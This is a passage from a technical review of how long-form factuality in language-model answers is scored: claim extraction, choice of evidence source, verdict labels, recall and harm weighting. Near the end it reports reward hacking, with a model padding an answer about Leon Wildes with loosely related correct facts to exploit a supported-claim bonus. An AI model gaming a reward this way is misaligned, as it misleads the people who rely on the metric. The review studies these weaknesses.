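Core, published in 2024, addresses both problems by choosing a subset of the claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. In the DnDScore experiment, it removed between 38% and 52% of the claims but changed the score by no more than four points. The largest drop, from 44.6% to 40.9%, was for claims split after adding context, as one would expect if repeated background had inflated the score. In the other cases, the source must have supported the removed claims about as often as the ones that remained. So in ordinary biographies, repetition wastes verification effort more than it distorts the average, though this would not hold for a model that had learned to pad its answers.

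Core also misses some repetition. It kept several claims from one biography of Dr. Dre that all meant he was a rapper.

### Medical advice

General-purpose extractors have particular trouble with medical answers, where the facts worth checking are often given as advice. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) tested these extractors on 300 answers that Llama 3.1 405B had produced by expanding doctors' replies on Reddit.

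FActScore's prompt splits conditional statements into separate claims. One answer said that if a patient's tests are rare or uncommon, the doctors may recommend a specialist who knows them better. The prompt extracted "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon", neither of which the answer asserted, and it extracted the recommendation to see a specialist without the "if" clause. It also turned sympathy and small talk into claims. For example, it extracted "The question is considered cute" from a reply to a question about whether men produce more gas than women.

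VeriScore has the opposite problem because its rule excludes advice and hypotheticals. It found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers, although each answer expands a doctor's reply. In a second collection of informal answers from Yahoo, it found none in 54%. It extracted nothing from one answer that mentioned starvation and laxatives as ways to lose weight, advised against them, and added that quick weight loss is never healthy. A medical source could confirm or refute that last statement.

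MedScore uses a new prompt with eight medical examples. It turns instructions into statements, so advice to take ibuprofen becomes a claim about ibuprofen that a verifier can check against a source, and it keeps any conditions attached to the advice. It leaves out sympathy and remarks about the individual case, such as "I spoke with your doctor". Huang and colleagues checked each extractor's claims with the same verifiers to isolate the effect of extraction.

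| Extractor | Claims per answer | Answers with no claims, % | Supported, GPT-4o from memory, % | Supported, medical texts, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 0 | 32.0 | 45.3 |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 0 | 70.5 | 63.0 |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 14.7 | 81.9 | 65.2 |

GPT-4o rated the same set of answers 32% or 82% supported, depending on which extractor produced the claims. It tended to mark badly formed claims as false, which explains much of FActScore's low figure. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model specialised in medicine, accepted most of those claims and rated FActScore's claims 84% supported. The averages leave out answers with no claims, so VeriScore's figures cover fewer answers than the other extractors' figures.

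Two annotators judged the claims from three of the answers, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. They considered 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, 28 of MedScore's 39, and 9 of VeriScore's 10. Three answers are far too few for reliable rates, but as in the examples, FActScore extracted mostly invalid claims, and VeriScore extracted mostly valid ones but few of them. Huang and colleagues also tried Core on MedScore's output. It removed 40% of the claims, but the valid share only rose from 72% to 73%, so it removed valid and invalid claims at about the same rate.

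### How finely to split

Two extractors can agree on what is verifiable but divide it into different claims. The Lindal table separates the claim that Marta Oslen opened the bridge, which the notice doesn't support, from the claim that she is an engineer, which it does. Merging them into "The engineer Marta Oslen opened the Lindal bridge" leaves two of five claims passing and lowers the score from 50% to 40%. Under VeriScore's rule, the opening, its date and Oslen's role might all count as one event. Only the bridge's length would then pass, and the score would be one out of four, or 25%.

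Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural end point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about California and New York banning plastic bags. It can be split into a claim about each state, then further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". For this reason, they did not evaluate how finely methods split sentences.

The effect is smaller on average over many texts than the Lindal example suggests. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied the same twelve models' biographies in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, changing only the splitting method. One of their methods follows Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which each of the simplest facts is about a property of one thing or a relation between things. They split 21 example sentences by hand on this principle and put them in the prompt. Another method uses a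 grammatical parser to find each verb and its arguments, then a language model to turn the pieces into sentences.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims that the original sentence supports, % | FActScore, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, a 2023 dataset | 20.2 | 98.1 | 33.0 |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2 | 35.3 |
| Prompt based on Russell | 43.5 | 96.0 | 33.0 |
| Grammatical parser | 33.2 | 86.0 | 24.1 |

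The Russellian prompt produced more than twice as many claims as WiCE's, but the average score was the same. The parser was the outlier because it made errors, not because it split the text more finely. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". No encyclopedia supports such claims, so the parser's mistakes lower the score of the model that wrote the biography. They can also change a ranking. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT with every other method but slightly lower with the parser, at 35.6% against 36.8%.

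Wanner and colleagues therefore recommend checking each claim against the sentence it came from and discarding any that the sentence doesn't support. This raised the average for every method, to 38.0% with FActScore's prompt and 27.6% with the parser. They prefer the Russellian prompt because it yields the most claims that pass, about 42 per biography. However, this criterion doesn't penalise overlap, so an extractor could score well by repeating claims.

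### Does finer splitting improve the verdicts?

The main argument for splitting text into small claims is that it isolates errors. A verifier that reads a long claim with one wrong detail may find evidence for the rest and miss the error, and a search for the whole claim may never find the page that contradicts it. But every extra claim is another chance to lose context or reach a wrong verdict, which may be why the MiniCheck paper reported no clear gain from splitting sentences. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and noise, in which the best method depends on the data.

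*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* compares methods that split text into claims of widely varying fineness. The task is to decide whether a whole sentence, passage or answer is supported. A verifier judges each claim, and the program combines the verdicts. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%. The biography column averages four test sets, and the other two columns cover general-knowledge answers from ChatGPT and long answers from Copilot. In those two columns, the results for the FActScore and VeriScore prompts come from *Decomposition Dilemmas*, which used a similar setup. DyDecomp, a 2025 system that learns when to split a text, is harder to compare with the rest because it used its own verifier, Llama 3 8B, while the other biography results come from MiniCheck 7B.

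| Extractor | Average claims per text | Biographies, % | ChatGPT answers, % | Copilot answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 70.4 | 53.9 | 50.2 |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 76.4 | 59.6 | 52.2 |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained extractor | 8.1 | 79.1 | 56.4 | 55.5 |

Methods that split text very finely or barely at all do worse than those in between. FActScore's prompt produces trivial and overlapping claims, and human reviewers of 25 answers found that its claims repeated one another for almost every sentence. DyDecomp usually leaves a text nearly whole. On the Copilot answers, it recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. This fits the argument for isolating errors, though DyDecomp's different verifier may also have contributed.

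But the evidence comes almost entirely from biographies. On the Copilot answers, no extractor was much better than guessing, so we can learn little from the comparison about how to split long, varied texts. The comparison also used yes-or-no verdicts rather than percentages, so wrongly rejecting one claim could fail a whole sentence.

### Extractors trained or repaired in 2026

The trained extractor in the table is a version of Llama 3.1 8B. It works through four steps in one model call: find the verifiable part of the sentence, add context, note relations such as cause or attribution, and write the claims. Its developers first trained it to imitate about 13,700 examples from the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several outputs and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. The reward has three equal parts: correct formatting,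 a quality checklist graded by another model, and a term for accurate verdicts:

verdict reward = 1 − (p − label)²

The label is 1 if the sentence is supported and 0 otherwise, and p is the geometric mean of the probabilities the verifier assigns to the separate claims.

Without the checklist, the verdict reward led the model to split sentences less. On biography sentences, a model trained only on this reward and on formatting produced 1.5 claims per sentence instead of 2.0, and its macro-F1 on the ChatGPT answers dropped from 68.6 to 64.9. The formula may be part of the reason, because it can give a lower reward for isolating an error in its own claim than for leaving the sentence whole. Suppose an unsupported sentence yields three claims with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Their geometric mean is 0.55, which gives a reward of 0.70. If the model leaves the sentence whole and the verifier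 gives it 0.2, the reward is 0.96.

Training with the initial imitation and all three parts of the reward raised average macro-F1 over the six test sets from 69.2 to 71.8, compared with 69.8 for VeriScore's prompt. This modest advantage may not extend far beyond biographies, which supplied the data for the reinforcement learning. VeriScore's prompt scored higher on the ChatGPT answers.

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) leaves the extractor unchanged and repairs its output. It uses a grammatical parser to find claims that still contain two statements, pattern matching to find missing names, dates and numbers, and an embedding comparison to find repeats. Simple rules then split, complete or delete the faulty claims. For example, if a sentence about Einstein yields "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", the program replaces "He" with his name. Tran and colleagues prove that, assuming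 a perfect parser, the repairs to compound and repeated claims always come to an end, because each one removes at least one such fault.

Repairs made by a language model carry no such guarantee, because the model can add new material. In their example, a model asked to improve "The bridge collapsed" adds that the road was blocked, which turns a simple claim into a compound one. In one test, about 4% of the model's repairs made the output more compound. The program therefore tries the rules first and allows the model one attempt.

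On 100 social-media-style sentences, the full procedure cut the share of compound claims produced by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 8.7% to 2.2%. But Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they built that test with the same rule for splitting at conjunctions that the repair uses. On 1,000 sentences that Wikipedia editors had split, the share fell only from 6.6% to 5.3%, and the rules alone made no difference.

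The check for repeats could also delete one of two contradictory claims before it reaches the verifier. The check treats two claims as duplicates if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.92 or more, and with some embedding models a sentence and its negation score higher than that.

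## 2024 to 2026: from Wikipedia to web search as the source

The score depends on what the verifier checks the extracted claims against. FActScore used Wikipedia, which suited biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. Since 2024, scorers meant for any subject have mostly used web search, which covers far more but varies in quality and changes from day to day.

### What "not supported" means for each kind of source

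When the source is a supplied document, a claim is unsupported if the document doesn't back it, and including it is usually an error even if it is true. A summary of the Lindal notice shouldn't mention a ferry, whether or not one existed. The document is by definition the whole source, so checkers don't need to look for evidence elsewhere.

A claim that a fixed reference such as Wikipedia doesn't support may be false or too obscure to appear there. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. In a random sample of 1,000 articles by GPT-5-mini, Wikipedia covered the subjects of only 567. But anyone who keeps a copy of a fixed reference can repeat the measurement.

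With live web search, "not supported" means only that a particular search found nothing to back the claim. The evidence may be on a page that the search missed, or further down a page of which the verifier received only a snippet.

Checking claims against the web instead of Wikipedia can raise or lower the score. Amatya and colleagues' biographies scored about twenty points higher against the web. But for Saeed and Razniewski's generated articles on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects, Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the claims and the web 76.3%. Their narrow web search used only the subject's name as the query, kept at most three pages from a list of 133 approved sites, and excluded Wikipedia.

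### How VeriScore reaches a verdict

VeriScore searches Google with the claim itself as the query. The verifier sees the title, link and snippet of up to ten results, but not the pages. Song and colleagues define three verdicts. A claim is supported if the results back every part of it and contradict none. It is contradicted if the results contradict some part and none supports that part. It is inconclusive if the results conflict on some part or don't address it.

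To find out how often each verdict occurs, three annotators judged 320 claims against the search results for each claim. All three labelled the same 50 claims and divided the other 270 among themselves. They agreed unanimously on 82% of the shared claims, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.73.

| Verdict | Claims | Share, % |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55 |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8 |
| Inconclusive, evidence missing | 128 | 40 |
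| Inconclusive, evidence conflicting | 7 | 2.2 |

Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive ones into a single "unsupported" label. Language models also did worse as verifiers when the prompt offered three verdicts instead of two. With the merged label, readers can no longer tell from a score of 55% whether the other 45% of claims were contradicted or inconclusive, though in this case nearly all were inconclusive.

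Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague to check, such as one about "a systematic review" of nicotine research that didn't identify the review. For others, the search results covered each part of the claim but not the connection between the parts. One claim was that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, but no snippet mentioned both stuffed tigers and the period. After examining 80 claims closely, Song and colleagues concluded that snippets often can't show whether an unsupported claim is made up.

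### Counting claims that the source doesn't settle

A scorer can count an unsettled claim as unsupported, drop it, or presume it true. The Lindal notice doesn't mention a ferry, so the score is 50% if the ferry claim counts as unsupported (three of six claims), 60% if the claim is dropped (three of five) and 67% if it is presumed true (four of six). The notice also leaves unclear whether Oslen opened the bridge. Applying the same rule to both claims gives 50%, 75% (three of four) or 83% (five of six).

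The gap was nearly as wide for GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia articles. Wikipedia covers 567 of the subjects, and for those it supported an average of 68.4% of an article's claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. Dropping the unsettled claims raises the score to 97.1%, and presuming them true would raise it to about 99%.

Saeed and Razniewski attribute the lower figure to gaps in Wikipedia rather than to false claims. Their program started from an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush and followed links to new subjects. The share of supported claims fell from 94.0% one link away to 56.0% six links away, while the share of contradicted claims never exceeded 2%. But a model that invented details about obscure subjects would produce the same pattern, because an encyclopedia rarely contradicts a detail it doesn't cover.

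*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) holds that a verifier should not accept a claim until the evidence establishes it. The paper also warns that allowing only "support" and "refute" as verdicts misclassifies claims whose evidence is inconclusive. Publishing separate shares of supported, contradicted and unsettled claims addresses both concerns and lets readers apply whichever scoring rule they prefer.

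The verifier can also answer "not enough information" when it has enough evidence to decide. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) had a small open model check 293 claims against collections of passages chosen from annotators' evidence. With a single search per claim, the system wrongly gave this answer for 34 claims, although the model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model itself reached no verdict, and in the other 18 automatic consistency checks overturned its verdict. For example, the model reasoned correctly that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day but entered "supported" as its verdict. The checks found no supporting passage and changed the answer to "not enough information".

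When the same system had to search full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model plan further searches didn't recover the loss.

Two verifiers can also disagree about how many claims the same source supports. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, which answers questions using Reddit comments. MiniCheck labelled 28.8% of the claims unsupported and a prompted language model labelled 11.0% unsupported, but only 8.7% were labelled unsupported by both. Both found the highest rate of unsupported claims in finance, so the comparison between subjects is more dependable than either overall rate.

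### The same claims checked against two sources

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher et al., 2026) compared models fine-tuned on scientific papers with the general models they were built from. Each model wrote 200-word paragraphs on 2,500 concepts from five fields, with most of the concepts coming from highly cited survey papers. VeriScore's extractor listed the claims in each paragraph. OpenFActScore then checked the claims against the relevant survey paper, and VeriScore checked the same claims against Google results from the past year.

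The scientific models scored slightly lower with both. Their median was 0.632 against 0.667 for the general models on OpenFActScore, and 0.600 against 0.647 on VeriScore. But across 15,000 paragraphs by six models, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.22. They even disagreed about whether OpenScholar, a scientific model that retrieves papers, was better than Llama 3.1, the model it was built from:

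| Model | OpenFActScore (survey paper) | VeriScore (web) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.650 | 0.604 |
| OpenScholar 8B | 0.628 | 0.629 |

Abu Ahmad and colleagues think the difference in sources is the most likely reason for the weak correlation. Differences between the scoring formulas may also contribute. OpenFActScore lowers the score of short answers, while VeriScore combines the share of claims that are supported with a measure of whether the answer has enough supported claims, in this case 19.

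A pilot study compared the verdicts on single claims with human judgments, so the scoring formulas did not affect the comparison. Two annotators per field, each with at least a bachelor's degree in that field, judged 958 claims from two of the models. They decided whether each claim was scientifically worth checking and, if so, whether it was factual.

| Comparison | Raw agreement, % | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
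| Between annotators, worth checking | 77 | 0.29 |
| Between annotators, factual | 72 | 0.30 |
| VeriScore with annotators, factual | 69 | 0.27 |
| OpenFActScore with annotators, factual | 61 | 0.05 |

VeriScore seems to agree with people almost as well as they agree with each other, but Abu Ahmad and colleagues warn that the annotators used VeriScore's search snippets as their main reference, so the agreement may come from shared evidence. This may also make the comparison unfair to OpenFActScore. Agreement among the annotators on what was factual also varied by field, from a kappa of 0.57 in the life sciences to 0.06 in the arts and humanities.

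### Checking a whole answer in one pass

Web-based scoring is expensive. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 scoring 400 GPT-4o answers with the version of VeriScore that prompts commercial models. VeriFastScore reduces the cost by searching once per sentence instead of once per claim. It pools the snippets, about 186 for a typical answer, and gives them with the answer to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which lists and labels all the claims in a single pass.

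This cut the average time per answer from about 104 seconds to 23. Rajendhran and colleagues report a 6.6-fold speed-up, although the ratio of these averages is about 4.5.

VeriFastScore gave the same label as VeriScore to 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different label to 18%, and missed 15%. The two methods' overall scores still correlate well. Training was necessary, because GPT-4o, prompted with three worked examples, matched VeriScore on only 19% of claims.

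VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's labels and may have learned the errors in them. In a manual check of 401 claims from 21 answers, the paper's first author found no claims that VeriFastScore had invented, but it had missed claims in 29% of the answers.

### Searching only for doubtful claims

*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead reduces the number of searches. Its extractor reads many sentences at once and labels each claim during extraction, using only the model's internal knowledge. FaStfact accepts that label without a search if it is definite and the model assigns it a probability above a set threshold. When Wan and colleagues scored 13 models this way, 58% to 78% of a model's claims typically needed no search.

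For the remaining claims, FaStfact downloads the full pages from the search results, which average about 7,000 words, compared with 24 for a snippet. A keyword search then picks out the passages most relevant to the claim. For example, one claim was that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore found too little evidence because the snippets gave growth rates for other periods. FaStfact found a table of yearly sales, which implies average growth of about 37% a year, and correctly rejected the claim.

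Wan and colleagues tested the scorers on 400 human-annotated answers. The scores combine the share of claims that are supported with a term for how close the number of supported claims is to the number annotators thought the extractor should find.

| Scorer | Average score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.792 | – |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 22,848 |
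| SAFE | 0.960 | 49,622 |

FaStfact's average is very close to the human one because larger errors cancelled out, as they did for FActScore. It scored biographies too high (0.677, against the human score of 0.522) and answers from HelloBench, a set of long open-ended tasks, too low (0.774 against 0.889). Its labels exactly matched the annotators' for 85.3% of claims overall but only 68.7% in biographies. The annotators made their judgements by reviewing FaStfact's claims and verdicts, which probably favoured it over the other scorers.

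Accepting claims from a model's memory also means that the score no longer measures only whether sources support the text. The poor results on biographies suggest that this is risky for little-known facts, which a model may confidently get wrong.

The annotations also suggest that contradictions are more common than VeriScore's study implied. People marked 8.1% of the claims as refuted (24% in biographies), 9.0% as lacking evidence and 1.3% as having conflicting evidence. The two studies used different texts, but people here could also read full pages and search by hand, which probably helped them settle claims that snippets would have left open.

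### Checking the sources that an answer cites

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) instructs models to cite a source for each factual claim and then checks the cited documents. The benchmark has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, and another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. For coding, where citations are rare, the judge looks for non-existent packages and functions instead.

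In the other three subjects, the judge first extracts claims together with their references. It then searches the web in up to five rounds, stopping when it has enough evidence, and downloads web pages and PDFs in full. Long documents don't fit easily into a prompt, so an embedding search selects up to about 1,500 words for the verdict. If the judge still can't reach a verdict, it passes the claim to a model that can search the web itself.

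Each claim gets one verdict on whether its reference is real and correct, and another on whether the reference supports the claim. The claim fails if either verdict is negative. In one example, a model cited the paper on SimpleQA, a question-answering benchmark, for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, so the claim would pass a check of the reference alone, but it fails the second check because SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

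Two annotators spent around ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The judge matched their consensus on whether the reference backed the claim in 87.9% of cases, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, which uses snippets, and 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search. The annotators agreed with each other in 92.5% of cases. The judge's lead over SAFE is only about seven claims, which is weak evidence that reading full documents helps.

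The separate verdicts show what web search improves. These are the failure rates on research questions for two models from late 2025:

| Model | False or incorrect references, % | Claims the reference doesn't back, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Search removed most of the bad references, but the cited papers still didn't support many of the claims. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. These rates use a stricter standard than a web-based score does, because a true claim fails if the model cites the wrong paper for it.

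When a paywall or dead link keeps the checker from opening a cited page, *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, records an error instead of counting the claim as unsupported.

### Sources that conflict, err or change

Scorers handle conflicting evidence differently. The verdict prompt in *ElementCheck* (2026) treats it as "not enough evidence", much as VeriScore does. FaStfact and *OpenFC* (2026) give it a separate label, so readers can distinguish disagreement between sources from a failed search. FaStfact's score still counts both against the text.

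A fixed reference can also contradict itself. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) looks for facts in one article that contradict another. It also describes WikiContradict, an earlier dataset built from passages that Wikipedia's editors had tagged as inconsistent. A scorer that uses only one of the two articles cannot detect the conflict.

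Web search can return unreliable pages. Abu Ahmad and colleagues found social media among the sources that VeriScore had used to check scientific claims. A list of approved sites, like Saeed and Razniewski's, keeps such pages out but leaves more claims unsettled. Of the 433 subjects in their sample that Wikipedia didn't cover, 28% had no usable page on the approved sites. DEER rates the website's reliability separately from whether the page supports the claim.

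The web also changes between measurements, so two models scored months apart may be checked against different evidence. *OpenFC* gives its verifier a cutoff date for evidence, which helps when a claim was true when written but no longer is. Saving the search results would let others repeat the check on the same evidence, though the result might still differ. Pavlíček and colleagues found that identical requests, with the same claim and passages, sometimes received different verdicts.

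## 2024 to 2026: what a high score can miss, and what happens when models are trained on it

Even a perfect verifier with a complete source judges only the claims an answer makes. A model can score 100% by making one safe claim and leaving out everything else the reader needs. Min and colleagues had warned that FActScore doesn't penalise short answers, and in 2024 SAFE added a measure of recall.

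### Rewarding answers for saying enough

SAFE's measure, F1@K, gives an answer full recall once it contains K supported claims. Song and colleagues adopted it for VeriScore. If an answer has T claims and the source supports S of them,

precision = S ÷ T

recall at K = S ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims gets zero. With K set to 20, two answers might compare like this:

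| Supported claims | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 20 of 30 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The second answer scores higher, although it has ten unsupported claims and the first has one. A reader with no time to check the claims might still prefer the first. Recall stops rising after 20 supported claims, so an answer with 40 supported claims out of 60 also gets 0.80.

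Nobody knows how many facts a good answer needs, so the choice of K is a guess. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they are testing, separately for each type of question, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B, using medians from several groups of models. F1@K was 0.442 with a K of 5 and 0.331 with a K of 29. The K of 5 came from a group that included five versions of a model that answers in a few words.

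*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) calls K "semi-arbitrary" and instead reports the number of supported claims alongside precision. This avoids guessing a value for K, but readers have to weigh the two figures themselves.

### Which facts are missing

F1@K counts supported claims no matter what they are about. A biography of Mary I could get full recall without mentioning that she became queen. Detecting that omission requires a list of facts the answer should contain.

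If a trusted reference answer exists, its claims can serve as the list. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes one such metric, Factual Correctness, which splits both texts into claims and lowers the answer's recall for each reference claim it lacks. The Lindal notice contains four facts: the bridge's opening date, length, cost and chief engineer. An answer that gives only the opening date has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%.

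*Beyond Precision*, from April 2026, builds the list of facts automatically and weights them. A search collects documents about the question, and a language model extracts facts from them and merges near-duplicates. The model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it answers the question) and for salience (how central it is to the subject).

importance = (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + (salience − 1) ÷ 4

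weighted recall = importance of the facts that the answer covers ÷ importance of all the listed facts

Suppose the model gives the Lindal opening date a 5 on both ratings and the other three facts a 3 on both. The date then has an importance of 2 and the others 1 each, so the recall of an answer that states only the date rises from 25% to 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

The paper tested six models on FActScore's 183 biography prompts and on 200 prompts each from LongFact, which asks for long answers on 38 topics, and LongForm, a set of varied writing requests. These are the results with all facts weighted equally:

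| Precision / recall, % | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 / 5.0 | 35.9 / 30.3 | 22.7 / 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 / 9.9 | 34.4 / 31.8 | 27.7 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3 / 3.0 | 36.5 / 34.7 | 20.1 / 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 / 4.8 | 35.5 / 37.9 | 20.7 / 6.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3 / 9.1 | 38.6 / 42.6 | 33.4 / 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 / 10.9 | 28.6 / 44.4 | 24.5 / 8.3 |

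The paper concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall. That holds for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The absolute figures also look too low, probably because the evidence was limited. The documents for a biography yielded an average of 11 facts, while the answers made about three times as many claims.

Writing more did not reliably raise recall. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made eight claims for every listed fact and had the best recall but the worst precision. GPT-4o mini made five claims per listed fact, had the best precision, and came within two points of Flash-Lite's recall.

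The models covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. However, a language model rated the facts' importance, and the paper doesn't compare its ratings with people's.

### Which errors matter most

Errors, like omissions, differ in importance. A vet who trusts a wrong drug dose may harm an animal, but a wrong publication year for a study has no such effect. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each claim by the harm it could do.

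VetScore checks answers to vets' questions against the excerpts that the answers cite. One prompt asks a language model to imagine that a claim is wrong and a vet acts on it, and to rate the harm from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). A separate prompt decides whether the excerpts support the claim. The score is:

weight of a claim = harm rating to the power 2.426

VetScore = weight of the supported claims ÷ weight of all the claims

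With this exponent, a claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as a claim rated 1, and claims rated 5 have half of the total weight if all five ratings are equally common. If an answer has nine claims rated 2 and one rated 5, and exactly one claim is unsupported, the plain percentage is 90%. VetScore is 49% if the unsupported claim is the one rated 5, and 95% if it is one of those rated 2.

Kartáč and colleagues had vets and veterinary students label 4,986 claims, with three people judging each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.62 on whether the excerpts support a claim and 0.46 on harm, both below the usual minimum of 0.667. The automatic ratings still matched the combined human ratings fairly well. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.78 for support and 0.74 for harm.

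The harm ratings are more useful for flagging dangerous passages than for improving a percentage. When Kartáč and colleagues added up the weight of the unsupported claims in each passage, using the ratings raised the correlation with the experts from 0.67 to 0.74. With the weighted percentage, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.76. Dividing by the total weight removes information about how dangerous a passage is overall, so the result depends mostly on the support verdicts.

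VetScore doesn't address omissions. An answer that leaves out a warning about a fatal drug interaction loses nothing.

### Meaning carried between claims

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that a text made up of supported claims can still mislead, because readers infer more than it states. Splitting a text into claims may lose what the claims imply together, even if each one stays true.

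A simple case is a text that reports true events in a misleading order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a couple, Amy and Mike. Mike was violent, the couple broke up, and Amy later went out with John. A version that puts the outing with John first makes it look like the cause of the violence, although each event happened.

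The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 source texts (TV transcripts and literary works), each with a faithful summary. GPT-4o mini split every summary into events. A program then shuffled the events, and GPT-4o mini turned them into a false text by writing them up one at a time as if each followed the last. The four difficulty levels differ in the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order, from 80–90% at the easiest to 5–15% at the hardest. Annotators read 200 of the false texts and found that nearly all had the same events as the original but a different meaning.

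Zheng and colleagues used AUC to measure how well each evaluator separates faithful texts from reordered ones. AUC is the chance that the evaluator scores a faithful text higher than a reordered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%.

| Evaluator | Easiest level | Hardest level | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| ROUGE-1 (shared single words) | 53.9 | 54.1 | 54.0 |
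| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reading the whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore does no better than chance, and a better verifier wouldn't help, because the source supports each fact. AlignScore does slightly better than chance, but that doesn't show that it detects order. ROUGE-1 doesn't measure order and still scores 54, presumably because the rewriting changed some of the words.

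DoveScore is the benchmark's companion scorer. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as an octopus having three hearts, and checks both kinds against the source. It then puts the supported events in the order the source gives and in the order the text gives, and compares the two:

order score = 1 − share of event pairs in the wrong order

DoveScore = share of facts that are events × event precision × order score + share that are descriptive × descriptive precision

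Suppose a text has eight events and two descriptive facts, all supported, but puts 7 of the 28 pairs of events in the wrong order. FActScore would give it 100%, while DoveScore would give it 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.80, because its order score is 0.75.

DoveScore is far better than FActScore at this task, but it scores only a point higher than the same model judging the whole text, and slightly lower at the hardest level. Unlike the whole-text judge, it can also show which facts failed. The test covers only English stories with one kind of distortion. GPT-4o mini wrote all the false versions and was also the best existing evaluator in the test. It was a small model even in 2024, so the score of 64.2 is weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

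### Using the score as a reward

These gaps matter more when developers train models to raise the score. Chen and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, which requires scoring a great many answers, so they ran VeriScore's steps in parallel. This cut the time to score an answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

The researchers expected a model trained only on precision to write less, since one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. A model could also exploit a bonus for the number of supported claims by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

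Their reward therefore has three terms:

reward = S ÷ (1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

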